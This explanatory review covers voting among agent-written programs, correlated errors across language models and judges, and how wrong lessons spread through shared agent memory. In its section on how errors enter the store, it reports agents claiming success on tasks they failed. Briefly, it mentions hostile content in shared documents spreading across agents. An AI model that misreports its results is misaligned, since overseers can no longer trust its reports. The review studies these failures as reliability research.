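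Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller fault, in measuring angles, better than it fits the circumcircle error. The specification doesn't say which of two equivalent ways to measure an angle, and they give different answers when the program compares numbers to limited precision. Versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, and some of the students had gone wrong in a similar place, with cosines. But whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, so the circumcircle error looks more like a misunderstanding that many models share.

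### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible trios of the 48 versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 trios never failed. They call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The figures are sound, but diversity explains little of the improvement.

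Most of the trios without failures contained at least two of the 27 versions that never failed, so their majority vote was always correct. There are 10,296 such trios, or 60% of all trios, hardly more than the 56% of single versions that never failed. In the remaining 7,000 trios, success depended on faulty versions failing on different inputs, and only 1,548 of these, or 22%, had no failures.

The fall in the average comes mostly from one bad program. That version failed 10,469 times, which is 56% of all single-version failures. On about 10,050 of those inputs it was the only version that failed, so any two other versions outvoted it. Removing these failures lowers the average of 387 by 209, about four-fifths of the whole improvement. Discarding that version would by itself have lowered the single-version average to 173.

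Voting did little to prevent the shared failures. A randomly chosen version has a 37.5% chance of belonging to the group that fails on the 419 inputs, and 31.3% of trios contain at least two members of that group. Running three programs instead of one therefore reduces the risk from the common mistake by only a sixth.

The vote does limit the damage from an unlucky choice, since a buyer would not know in advance which program was the bad one and no trio failed more than 419 times. More testing would have been a cheaper protection against the bad program. A version that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests but only a 0.5% chance of passing 500. Those extra tests would probably not have caught the circumcircle mistake, because a version that fails 419 times in a million would still pass 500 random tests about 81% of the time.

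Ron and colleagues ran each combination once on one small problem, so another run could well produce a different outlier. The 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test had no failures, which may reflect better models or luck. The models they used, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, now have successors.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more problems. The researchers started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed very short ones and those that nearly all or hardly any programs solved, which left 224. Each of twelve models wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompts, for a total of 900 programs per problem. One prompt was a plain request, another told the model to reason step by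 step, and the third encouraged an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

To see whether two programs failed together, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, the expected overlap is

*F*₁*F*₂/*T*.

Two programs that each fail three of ten tests should therefore share 0.9 failures on average. Nogueira and colleagues score each pair of programs by subtracting this expected number from the actual number of shared failures, then dividing the difference by its standard deviation. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

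Part of that rise comes from the number of tests, *T*, because the score cannot exceed √(*T* − 1). That maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the 21 or so edge cases per problem. Dividing each average by its maximum gives an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases. Programs still fail more alike on edge cases, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

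Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of voting survives this overlap. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is

(*R*_vote − *R*_single) / (*R*_independent − *R*_single).

Here *R*_single is the average reliability of the programs in a group, *R*_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and *R*_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the same programs failed independently. A value of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means that it gave no improvement. A program or vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test.

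Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. These rounded figures imply that groups of independent programs would have reached about 0.93 and 0.95. The reliability figures probably leave out edge cases, because only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test when edge cases were included.

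The same measure ranks the possible sources of diversity:

| What the versions share or vary | Three versions, same | Three versions, different | Five versions, same | Five versions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helps most, mixing languages helps somewhat, and mixing prompts hardly helps. The groups in the "same language" and "same prompt" columns do fairly well because they could still mix models. All twelve models were more effective when grouped with other models than with copies of themselves.

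*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found a similar result for prompts in competition mathematics. Prompting a model to begin with small cases in one attempt and to work backwards in another, so that its errors would be less alike, did not improve the vote. The model's own accuracy mattered far more.

### Why groups from one model looked more reliable

Groups of three programs from the same model had a reliability of 0.92 and groups of five had 0.94, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for groups that mixed models. This seems to contradict the ranking, but same-model groups did better because strong models passed the first filter more often and so supplied more of those groups.

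Suppose a strong model has 60 programs left after the filter and a weak one has 20. The strong model's programs can form 34,220 same-model trios, and the weak model's only 1,140. The strong model therefore supplies 75% of the programs but 97% of the same-model trios, while every mixed trio includes at least one program from the weak model. The same-model average almost entirely reflects the strong model, so its high value is not evidence that copies of one model back each other up well.

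Redundancy effectiveness corrects for this, but a buyer still needs the absolute figures, because a group of mediocre programs can realise a large share of its possible gain and still be worse than one good program. The strongest pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 in groups of three, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. No combination beat the best single model. In Hatton's choice between several versions and one good one, these results favour the one good version, provided that the buyer can identify it.

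Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they used totals such as the grid's size to determine whether values on a grid were connected, when the answer depended on where the values lay. A vote can benefit from the different failure patterns, but programs with the same fault give little assurance about inputs outside the tests. On another problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs because they repeated a step many times where a short calculation would do. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models did not make the mistake.

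### Pairs in which one right answer is enough

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) reach the most favourable of the three verdicts in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, which applies the difficulty models to 1-out-of-2 pairs. They chose three contest problems for which people had submitted thousands of programs before language models could write code. For each problem, they requested 24,800 programs from 14 models, in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They kept every generated program that passed at least one test, and one such program per human author in each language.

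The study divides the average failure probability of a single program by that of a pair, so a ratio of 10 means that pairs fail a tenth as often. One comparison included the poor programs and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest temperature, pairs of model-written programs had ratios of 3.5 and 4.7 on two of the three problems. On the third, Factors and Factorials, the ratio was about 1.15 at every temperature. Higher temperatures made failures less alike but also produced fewer programs that worked at all.

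Pairing a model's program with a person's gave ratios of about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2 on the three problems. Model pairs had reached 3.5 on the problem where the mixed pair got 2.3, so the mixed pair did better on only two of the three. Its result on one of those two, Factors and Factorials, is less impressive because the human program probably accounted for most of it. Model-written programs failed often on nearly every test of that problem, possibly because of the required output format.

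Almeida and colleagues then discarded the least reliable programs step by step to see what happens as programs improve. On the 3n+1 problem, when single programs failed on average once in 10,000 tests, the ratio was 168 for human pairs, 3,345 for model pairs and 6,342 for mixed pairs. On Factovisors, at an average of one failure in 100,000 tests, it was 212 for human pairs, 119 for model pairs and 407 for mixed pairs. In some pools, human and model programs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

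The tests for 3n+1 show where such differences can come from. Each test gives two numbers, and the program has to examine every starting value between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%. In the ranges that Almeida and colleagues used, exactly 3,725 pairs have the larger number first. It seems very likely that many people wrote a loop that counts up from the first number to the second, which does nothing when the first is larger. The commercial models mostly avoided this mistake, perhaps because their training data included discussions of this well-known problem. The same 3,725 tests were also hard for the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

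#### Ratios that count perfect programs

Some of the largest ratios reflect the size of the pool rather than how differently programs fail. On 3n+1, at an average of one failure in ten million, model pairs were about 11,500 times as reliable as single programs. The pool contained 11,503 programs that had never failed. If one faulty program remains alongside them, the chance of drawing it is 1/11,504 and the chance of drawing it twice is the square of that, so the ratio is 11,504 whatever the fault is.

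The same arithmetic fits Factors and Factorials. The ratio for model pairs was 1,206, and 1,205 of the models' programs had never failed. For human pairs it was 2,093, and 2,091 human programs had never failed. At this extreme, people appear to have an advantage over models only because more of their programs never failed. Almeida and colleagues warn that when a pool has few faulty programs left, one remaining type of fault can inflate the gains. They also treat the ratio of 2.9 million for people paired with open-weight models as an anomaly. At that failure rate, independence would give a ratio of 100,000.

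Ratios for pairs in different languages have the same weakness. On 3n+1, pairs of C++ and Java programs had a ratio of 44,378 when models wrote them and 193 when people did. Almeida and colleagues conclude that changing the language makes a model construct its solution differently. That may be true of some faults, but Ron and colleagues found the same circumcircle mistake in all three of their languages, and Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest effect. Forcing a language also has a drawback, since 66% of the Pascal programs for 3n+1 were useless.

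#### Why the three verdicts are compatible

A 1-out-of-2 pair needs only one correct version, while a vote among three needs two. Among the agents' programs for the interceptor problem, at least two members share the 419 failures in 31.3% of trios, which is enough to decide the vote, but both members share them in only 13.6% of pairs. On average, these programs would fail 57 times in a million as 1-out-of-2 pairs, 131 times as voting trios and 387 times singly, so pairs would do better than trios even though the programs are just as alike.

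The two studies also measure the benefit of pairing differently. Almeida and colleagues divide the failure rate of a single member by that of the pair, so a pair can look thousands of times better and still fall far short of independence. If each member failed one time in ten million, an independent pair would have a ratio of ten million, not 11,500. Nogueira and colleagues compare the gain with what independence would allow, so the same overlap in failures makes the gain look small.

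For the online shop, the favourable result applies when one agent writes migrations and a reviewer can veto them, but not when two agents only propose different migrations, because something still has to choose between them. The human programs in the study also predate AI assistance. People who now write code with a model's help may make mistakes more like the model's than these ratios suggest.

### Better models can share more of their mistakes

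Tests outside programming cover many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

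Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on errors. On Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the other leaderboard, the company mattered about as much as accuracy, and sharing an architecture added nearly 8 points. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

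Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they should agree by chance on about 65% of them (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they agree on 80%, the similarity measure is about 0.42. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, those in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty alone did not explain the trend.

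Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. An evaluator from another vendor could therefore still approve mistakes it would have made itself.

The newest test uses models close to today's frontier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges,

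*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three it gives about 1.4. The formula describes how much information the judges provide together and does not predict the accuracy of their vote, which was 93.3%.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, because when a question's label (its official answer) is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error. For models that are right 92% of the time, even a few wrong labels could account for a large part of their apparent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation among ten weaker judges hardly changed, but this does not show whether wrong labels affect the correlation among the stronger ones.

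Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where stronger models' failures were less like those of the other models. Both findings can be right, because the study compared its strong models mostly with weak ones, which share simple mistakes that strong models avoid. Hossain and colleagues likewise found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight judges. A strong model can therefore fail differently from weak models and still fail like other strong ones. Nobody has yet repeated the coding experiments with a large set of frontier models, so it is uncertain how far the judging results apply to coding.

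### Mixing vendors and countries

Derek Jones, a software researcher who writes the Shape of Code blog, has proposed another approach to diversity, using models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and American ones. He pointed out in a mailing-list discussion (Jones, 2026, *N-version programming moves the goal posts*) that this is easy to do, while hiring programmers from different cultures is hard. He offered no data, but the idea is reasonable enough to test.

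There is little evidence that pairing models from different countries makes their failures less correlated. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the pair with the least correlated failures consisted of two American models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most correlated pair combined an American model, Claude 3 Haiku, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. This comparison is not a fair test, because both models in the second pair were weak and made the simple mistakes that weak models share. A fair test would compare pairs of similar ability from the same country and from different countries. National origin also may not matter much for programming, since models everywhere probably learn from the same public code.

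Researchers have done more testing of mixing vendors, and the results are discouraging for models of similar ability. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges all came from different model families, and belonging to the same family raised the correlation by only 0.047 on average. Better ways of weighting the votes did not help much, as the best stable method recovered at most 11% of the loss from correlated errors, even with the right answers available for tuning.

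Some pairs of models do seem to differ. On 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the size of Claude's deviations had a correlation of only 0.12 with the size of Gemini's, while correlations within a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. This suggests that averages over many pairs can hide useful ones, and that a company should measure the pair it intends to use. Because the correlation is between sizes of deviations, it does not show that Claude and Gemini would rarely fail on the same migration.

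A large, varied group of models can also be less accurate than its best member. Fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Hossain and colleagues had mixed results when they added weak judges to strong ones. The vote of all eleven judges was less accurate than that of the three best in one set of cases and more accurate in another.

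Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models that judged the outcomes of real-world questions. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual vote was right 82.9% of the time. The models usually failed together because the evidence retrieved for a question was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, and using a different model would not have improved that evidence.

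## How a wrong lesson becomes a shared fault

Different models can fail together when they rely on the same misleading evidence, and a lesson store holds evidence that the agents write themselves. One agent's mistake spreads through the store in five steps. An evaluator counts a bad or lucky outcome as a success, a model turns the run into a general rule, the harness retrieves the rule for similar tasks, agents follow it, and their results enter the store as further support for the rule. Researchers have studied all five steps, but mostly with one agent at a time.

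### How an error gets into the store

Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared their claims with the actual state of the test environment. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents claimed success in 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, but in 45–48% of failures in domains where the agent alone could act. On another benchmark, AppWorld, the rate was 75.8% among coding agents that stated whether they had finished.

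Language models were poor at catching these false claims. A judge's score is the probability that it rates a false success as more suspicious than another run picked at random, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five judges and five prompts, no judge-prompt combination scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

The online shop's first migration was different because it did work, thanks to the site being off that night. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reviews evidence and arguments that luck, noise and errors can enter the notes agents write for themselves, and points out that people also judge decisions by their outcomes. Failures can produce wrong lessons too. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes agents that misdiagnose a failure, store the diagnosis and keep acting on it, even though the environment restates the correct task at every attempt. In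 some environments, the agents did worse with this memory than with none.

Turning a run into a rule adds errors. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent received a stream of tasks while a model kept rewriting its notes. The agent was right 43.2% of the time, compared with 76.6% when it kept raw records of past runs instead. Adding new notes without rewriting old ones gave 50.0%, so most of the loss came from summarising the runs rather than from rewriting the notes. The models grouped runs that did not belong together and dropped distinctions that mattered. In the shop's case, the lost distinction was whether the site was on.

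Some systems also store a score with each memory. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this score works like a reward when the agent or a related model assigns it and it affects which memories the agent trusts. The agent then retrieves a wrong answer more often if that answer has a high score.

### Agents follow what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the next steps most carefully, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following.

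The experiments used three agents. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 situations, and one identified the type of network attack in 1,200 samples of traffic. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task.

As the stores filled, the similarity of outputs rose with the similarity of tasks. This is weak evidence, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues got stronger evidence by rerunning the driving agent with the same records retrieved for each task, but with the correct path in place of the one the agent had stored. The agent did better almost at once. When the store had accepted every record, or every record that a model approved, its lead over the original run grew as the tasks went on. Only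 the stored outputs differed between the runs, so errors in them must have caused the original run's worse performance.

They also varied which records entered the store. The scores are the percentage of tasks done correctly:

| Records added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the first 100–180 | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
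| Those a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that were correct | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Those that were correct, with unhelpful ones deleted later | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. The last two rows depend on a comparison with the known right answer. Xiong and colleagues used this comparison as a stand-in for a human reviewer, but few companies have a known right answer for every task.

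With a model as evaluator, the hospital agent was nearly twice as accurate as it was with the fixed store, even though at least 58% of the new records were wrong. The evaluator let in 1,781 new records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. Perhaps a program that runs but gives a wrong answer still helps the next agent learn how to query the database. If so, a wrong record can still be useful, which makes it harder to decide what to delete.

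Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if agents had used it more than a handful of times and had done badly on average. The deletions helped all three agents when the scores were correct. When a model assigned the scores, the deletions cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below its accuracy with no new records. At the shop, an evaluator that approves every one-step migration would give the wrong note a perfect history, so this rule would keep the note.

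Better retrieval would not solve the problem. Across three memory systems in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of errors came after the system had found the relevant memory. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) describes one such failure, in which an agent finds a skill on the right topic but treats its examples and defaults as requirements. In one spreadsheet task, an agent with a skill entered a bare ratio instead of the required percentage.

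### Errors that outlive the rule

Suppose an engineer at the shop finds the wrong note and deletes it. By then, other agents have followed it on quiet nights without trouble, and the records of their runs are still in the store. A model that later looks for lessons in those records may well write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Unlike ordinary propagation, it doesn't require the original note, only the records of what agents did while they followed it.

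Wang, Panaganti and Zhou present suggestive evidence that faulty rules lead agents to produce more faulty rules. They flagged a stored rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. They then traced which rules came from runs in which an agent had seen a flagged rule. In most of the six settings, these rules were more likely than others to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents would retrieve the same kinds of rule for them and fail regardless of the rules. The researchers state that the association does not establish a cause, and they give no group sizes.

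An experiment in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates a simpler loop. A model kept a running total of purchases, and after each purchase it compressed its notes to fit a small memory. The experimenters planted one wrong subtotal at the start. In the longest chains, about seven of the eight later totals were wrong. Without the planted error, no totals were wrong. A correction at the end rarely helped, because the memory no longer contained the purchases needed to recalculate the total.

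Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which keeps records of runs and their outcomes but never stores rules. When a new task arrives, the system looks up how different kinds of guidance worked on similar tasks. It then either gives the agent raw records or has a model write guidance for that one task, drawing on past successes or past failures. The system discards the guidance after the task.

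The tests covered household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), with three open-weight models on each. After ten rounds of learning, average success on new tasks was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with raw records alone, 49.0% with stored rules alone and 49.3% with both records and rules. An agent with no memory averaged about 41%, so stored rules usually helped, but less than the records they were drawn from.

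The cleaner comparison changed only whether the system stored the guidance afterwards. Storing it lowered success in all four settings. On household tasks, it cut the success rate of the model Llama-4-Scout from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% it reached with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate on the same tasks fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

Anti-Persistence does not break the loop completely, because the stored runs may still contain errors, and Xiong and colleagues showed that agents copy those too. The record of the shop's first migration would remain, but a model would read it with the new task in view and might notice that the site will be running this time.

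### A preference that spread on one model

In the shop's case, the evaluator has a blind spot. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) asked whether an evaluator's bias can reach later agents through memory, even if a fair evaluator judges those agents. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which to store. A second agent then answered new questions using either these memories or ones a fair evaluator had chosen. Liu measured the distance between the two sets of scores.

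With an older DeepSeek model, V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). When a model summarised the memories first, the bias weakened and the distance fell to 2.03, probably because summaries are shorter. In the streaming test, by contrast, summarising badly damaged lessons. The effect was detectable even when only a fifth of the memories were biased.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, showed no effect, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A bias towards answers that cite authorities appeared to spread in one early run but not in any of 15 later ones. In some of those later runs, the candidate answers scored about the same however many authorities they cited. The evaluator then had little basis for favouring answers that cited more, so the bias may never have reached the memory.

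The experiment was also small, with 12 training tasks and six test tasks, and the biased memories averaged 298 words, only eight more than the fair ones. Liu says evaluator scores lie between 0 and 1, so a distance of 13 is hard to interpret. The result shows at most that a stylistic habit can pass from one agent to another through memory on a susceptible model, and a slightly overlong answer is a very different fault from a failed migration.

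### Three claims about shared lessons

These experiments are easy to read as proof that shared lessons make fleets fail together. That conclusion contains three separate claims.

First, lessons carry errors from one task to another. Researchers have measured this well, in Xiong and colleagues' test with corrected records and in the planted subtotal. In another test, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou gave an agent matched skills with right or wrong rules on 30 AppWorld tasks. It succeeded on 40% with the right rules, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The agent did clearly better with the right rules than with the wrong ones, but the difference between wrong rules and none is about one task.

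The second claim is that agents sharing a store make the same errors. When the agents are copies of one model, this follows fairly directly from the first claim. An agent that remembers only what is in the store is no different on its fiftieth task from a fresh copy reading the same store. There is also some direct evidence: Wang and colleagues, in their study of long-running agents, cite an experiment in which hostile content in shared documents reached 60–80% of agents over up to eight handoffs. Honest mistakes might spread less easily, since nobody designed them to spread. There is hardly any evidence for the claim when the agents run on different models.

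The third claim is that sharing a store makes agents fail together more often than they already do because of their common base model. This is the claim that matters for a fleet, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

#### What a test would have to separate

The contents of a store depend partly on chance, because they depend on which runs happened first. Popov and Littlewood's formula for shared tests therefore applies here, with stores in place of test sets. It compares two agents that share one store with two that read separate stores filled independently. Sharing raises the probability that both agents fail on a task by an amount equal to the variance, across possible stores, of one agent's chance of failing on that task. The third claim is that this variance is large. The comparison assumes that sharing leaves each agent's own failure rate unchanged.

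Suppose an agent fails on 10% of column renames without the wrong note and on 90% with it. Suppose also that one store in ten contains the note. Each agent then fails 18% of the time. With separate stores, two agents both fail about 3.2% of the time (0.18²). With a shared store, both fail 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²), nearly three times as often.

But suppose the base model uses one-step migrations so often that agents fail on 85% of renames even without the note. Two agents will both fail about 73% of the time whether or not they share a store. A shared store adds coincident failures only where it changes what the model does.

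There is evidence that sharing a base model can by itself cause many coincident failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Part of this could be a cascade, because one agent handed its work to the other, but the effect also appeared among agents that never saw each other's output. The two percentages imply that when either agent failed, the other also failed at least 90% of the time, so a shared store could hardly have made failures coincide more on missions like those.

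*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) comes closer to the third claim. Copies of one model played the card game Hanabi and had to work out what their teammates knew. They were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Shared difficulty explained most of this, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and reading the same transcript explained only part. A store of lessons could have a larger or smaller effect than a transcript of the current game.

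Other studies compare shared stores with private ones but measure overall performance. *CoMem* (2026) found that teams with a conventional shared memory often did worse than teams with none. On one planning benchmark, success fell from 67.78% to 59.53% with one such memory and to 52.80% with another. The paper attributes this to a build-up of unverified notes and to agents becoming too alike. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory* (2026) also argues that pooled memory erodes the differences between agents. Both explanations are plausible, but a lower average does not show that agents failed on the same tasks.

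*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) may be the best template for the missing experiment. It gave pairs of agents either one shared store or two private ones and held everything else the same. When GPT-6 Astra agents had a shared store and instructions that included a sentence about rechecking it, pairs succeeded together in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in a separate one. With private stores, they never did. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded even with a shared store. This is good evidence that a shared store can link the behaviour of two agents, and that the link depends heavily on the model.

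A test of the third claim would use the same switch but count joint failures on identical tasks. It should compare a shared store with separate stores of equal size and quality, rather than with no store, because removing the store would also change how often each agent fails on its own.

### Expiry, provenance and withdrawal

A company can remove lessons it knows are wrong without waiting for that experiment. One option is to let lessons expire. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that agents had rarely or never retrieved during a recent period, which shrank the stores by 60–85% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. But this method removes the notes that do the least harm, and it would keep the migration note because agents still use it. For that note, a better rule would make even popular notes expire unless they pass a new test.

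Another approach is to record each note's provenance, meaning where it came from and what agents did with it. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested marks that let a reader discount notes an agent had written itself. The marks changed outcomes only when they were related to whether a note was true, and in the paper's experiments they were not.

Provenance is more useful for counting support correctly. If ten agents follow the migration note and each stores a success, the store contains eleven notes in its favour but only one independent source. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compares policies that include a vote counting independent sources instead of notes.

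Withdrawing a note also depends on provenance. *MemRL* (2026) takes the optimistic view that a system can quickly prune contaminated memories once someone identifies them. If errors reproduce, though, the shop would have to delete the note and also find every run in which an agent had seen it, along with every later note drawn from those runs. That is possible only if the harness logged which notes each agent read. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the work they surveyed, which deals far more with accumulating memories than with undoing them.

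### Can a model check its own lessons?

It would be better to stop a wrong lesson before it enters the store, but Xiong and colleagues' results show that success depends heavily on who does the checking. Hu and colleagues also found that higher admission thresholds slowed the growth of agents' experience, which hurts most when a store is new.

A stronger model can help by screening new rules. When Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 do this in the online-shopping test, success with stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. That was still below the 56.0% achieved by Anti-Persistence, which writes guidance afresh for each task. Adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success to 44.0%.

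Many companies will use the same model to write lessons and to check them. The checker's accuracy on lessons in general then matters less than its accuracy on the wrong lessons that this model writes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed lessons are wrong, and the checker approves 10% of wrong lessons in an ordinary test. Then 5 wrong lessons get through if the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's, but 30 get through if it approves 60% of the mistakes its own model makes.

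The evidence on base models suggests the second case is closer to the truth. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model fail together more than programs from different models, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* concludes that a second copy of a model provides almost no independent evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore proposes that different models build and verify software, and that companies measure the overlap in the models' errors again after every update. It adds that, however many models are used, they will still judge the work against a specification they did not write and cannot question.

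A checker's accuracy may depend more on what it sees than on which model it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk and asked a model to find them. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34–76% of runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the faultless versions of those runs exactly as often, because the text it saw was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 faultless runs.

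A script produced the faultless runs, so the model was not checking its own copy's work, and the faults were visible in the steps. The record of the shop's first migration contains no such visible fault, so any model, whether or not it wrote the note, would need a trial on a running site to find the mistake.

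## Dividing lesson stores by tenant, task or model family

A company that cannot catch every wrong lesson can still limit how many agents read each one. It can group its agents by customer, kind of task or base model, and give each group a partition of the lesson store that no other group reads or writes. Each way of dividing the store stops some wrong lessons from spreading but not others, and each deprives agents of useful experience from other groups.

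### Tenant boundaries

A tenant is one customer of a shared service. If the online shop rents its coding agents from a vendor, the shop is one tenant and its competitors may be others. The vendor separates tenants' notes mainly for confidentiality, since a note about the shop's payment system could help a competitor or an attacker. This separation also keeps the shop's wrong migration note from breaking another company's site. But every agent at the shop can still read the note. And if all the tenants' agents share a base model and an evaluator, agents elsewhere may write the same note on their own.

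A boundary works only if the software enforces it every time an agent reads a note. Margalit and colleagues tested this on MemClaw, their own product, with four groups of six agents, all in one tenant. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one that only its group should see and one that only it should see. Every agent then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 returned the secret, and four of the 28 permitted searches missed it.

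They found a second leak. An agent with no right to read other groups' notes could fetch one directly if it knew the note's identifier, because MemClaw checked only whether the agent belonged to the right tenant. MemClaw's operator fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts all failed.

These tests show how partitions can leak, but they do not give a general leak rate. In another test by the same team, agents searched for other groups' notes 80 times and found none. The whole study used a single tenant, so it did not measure leaks between customers. Leaks matter for reliability even when the notes don't need to be secret, because a company that wrongly believes its groups read different notes will underestimate how often they fail together.

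Partitions also make corrections harder. If the wrong migration note exists in several partitions, correcting it in one leaves the other copies unchanged, and agents that read those copies keep following them. Within a single store, by contrast, MemClaw marked the older of two contradictory notes as outdated within about six seconds in all 90 cases where it had accepted both. It had rejected 206 of the 400 notes in that test, partly because the test program worded them so similarly.

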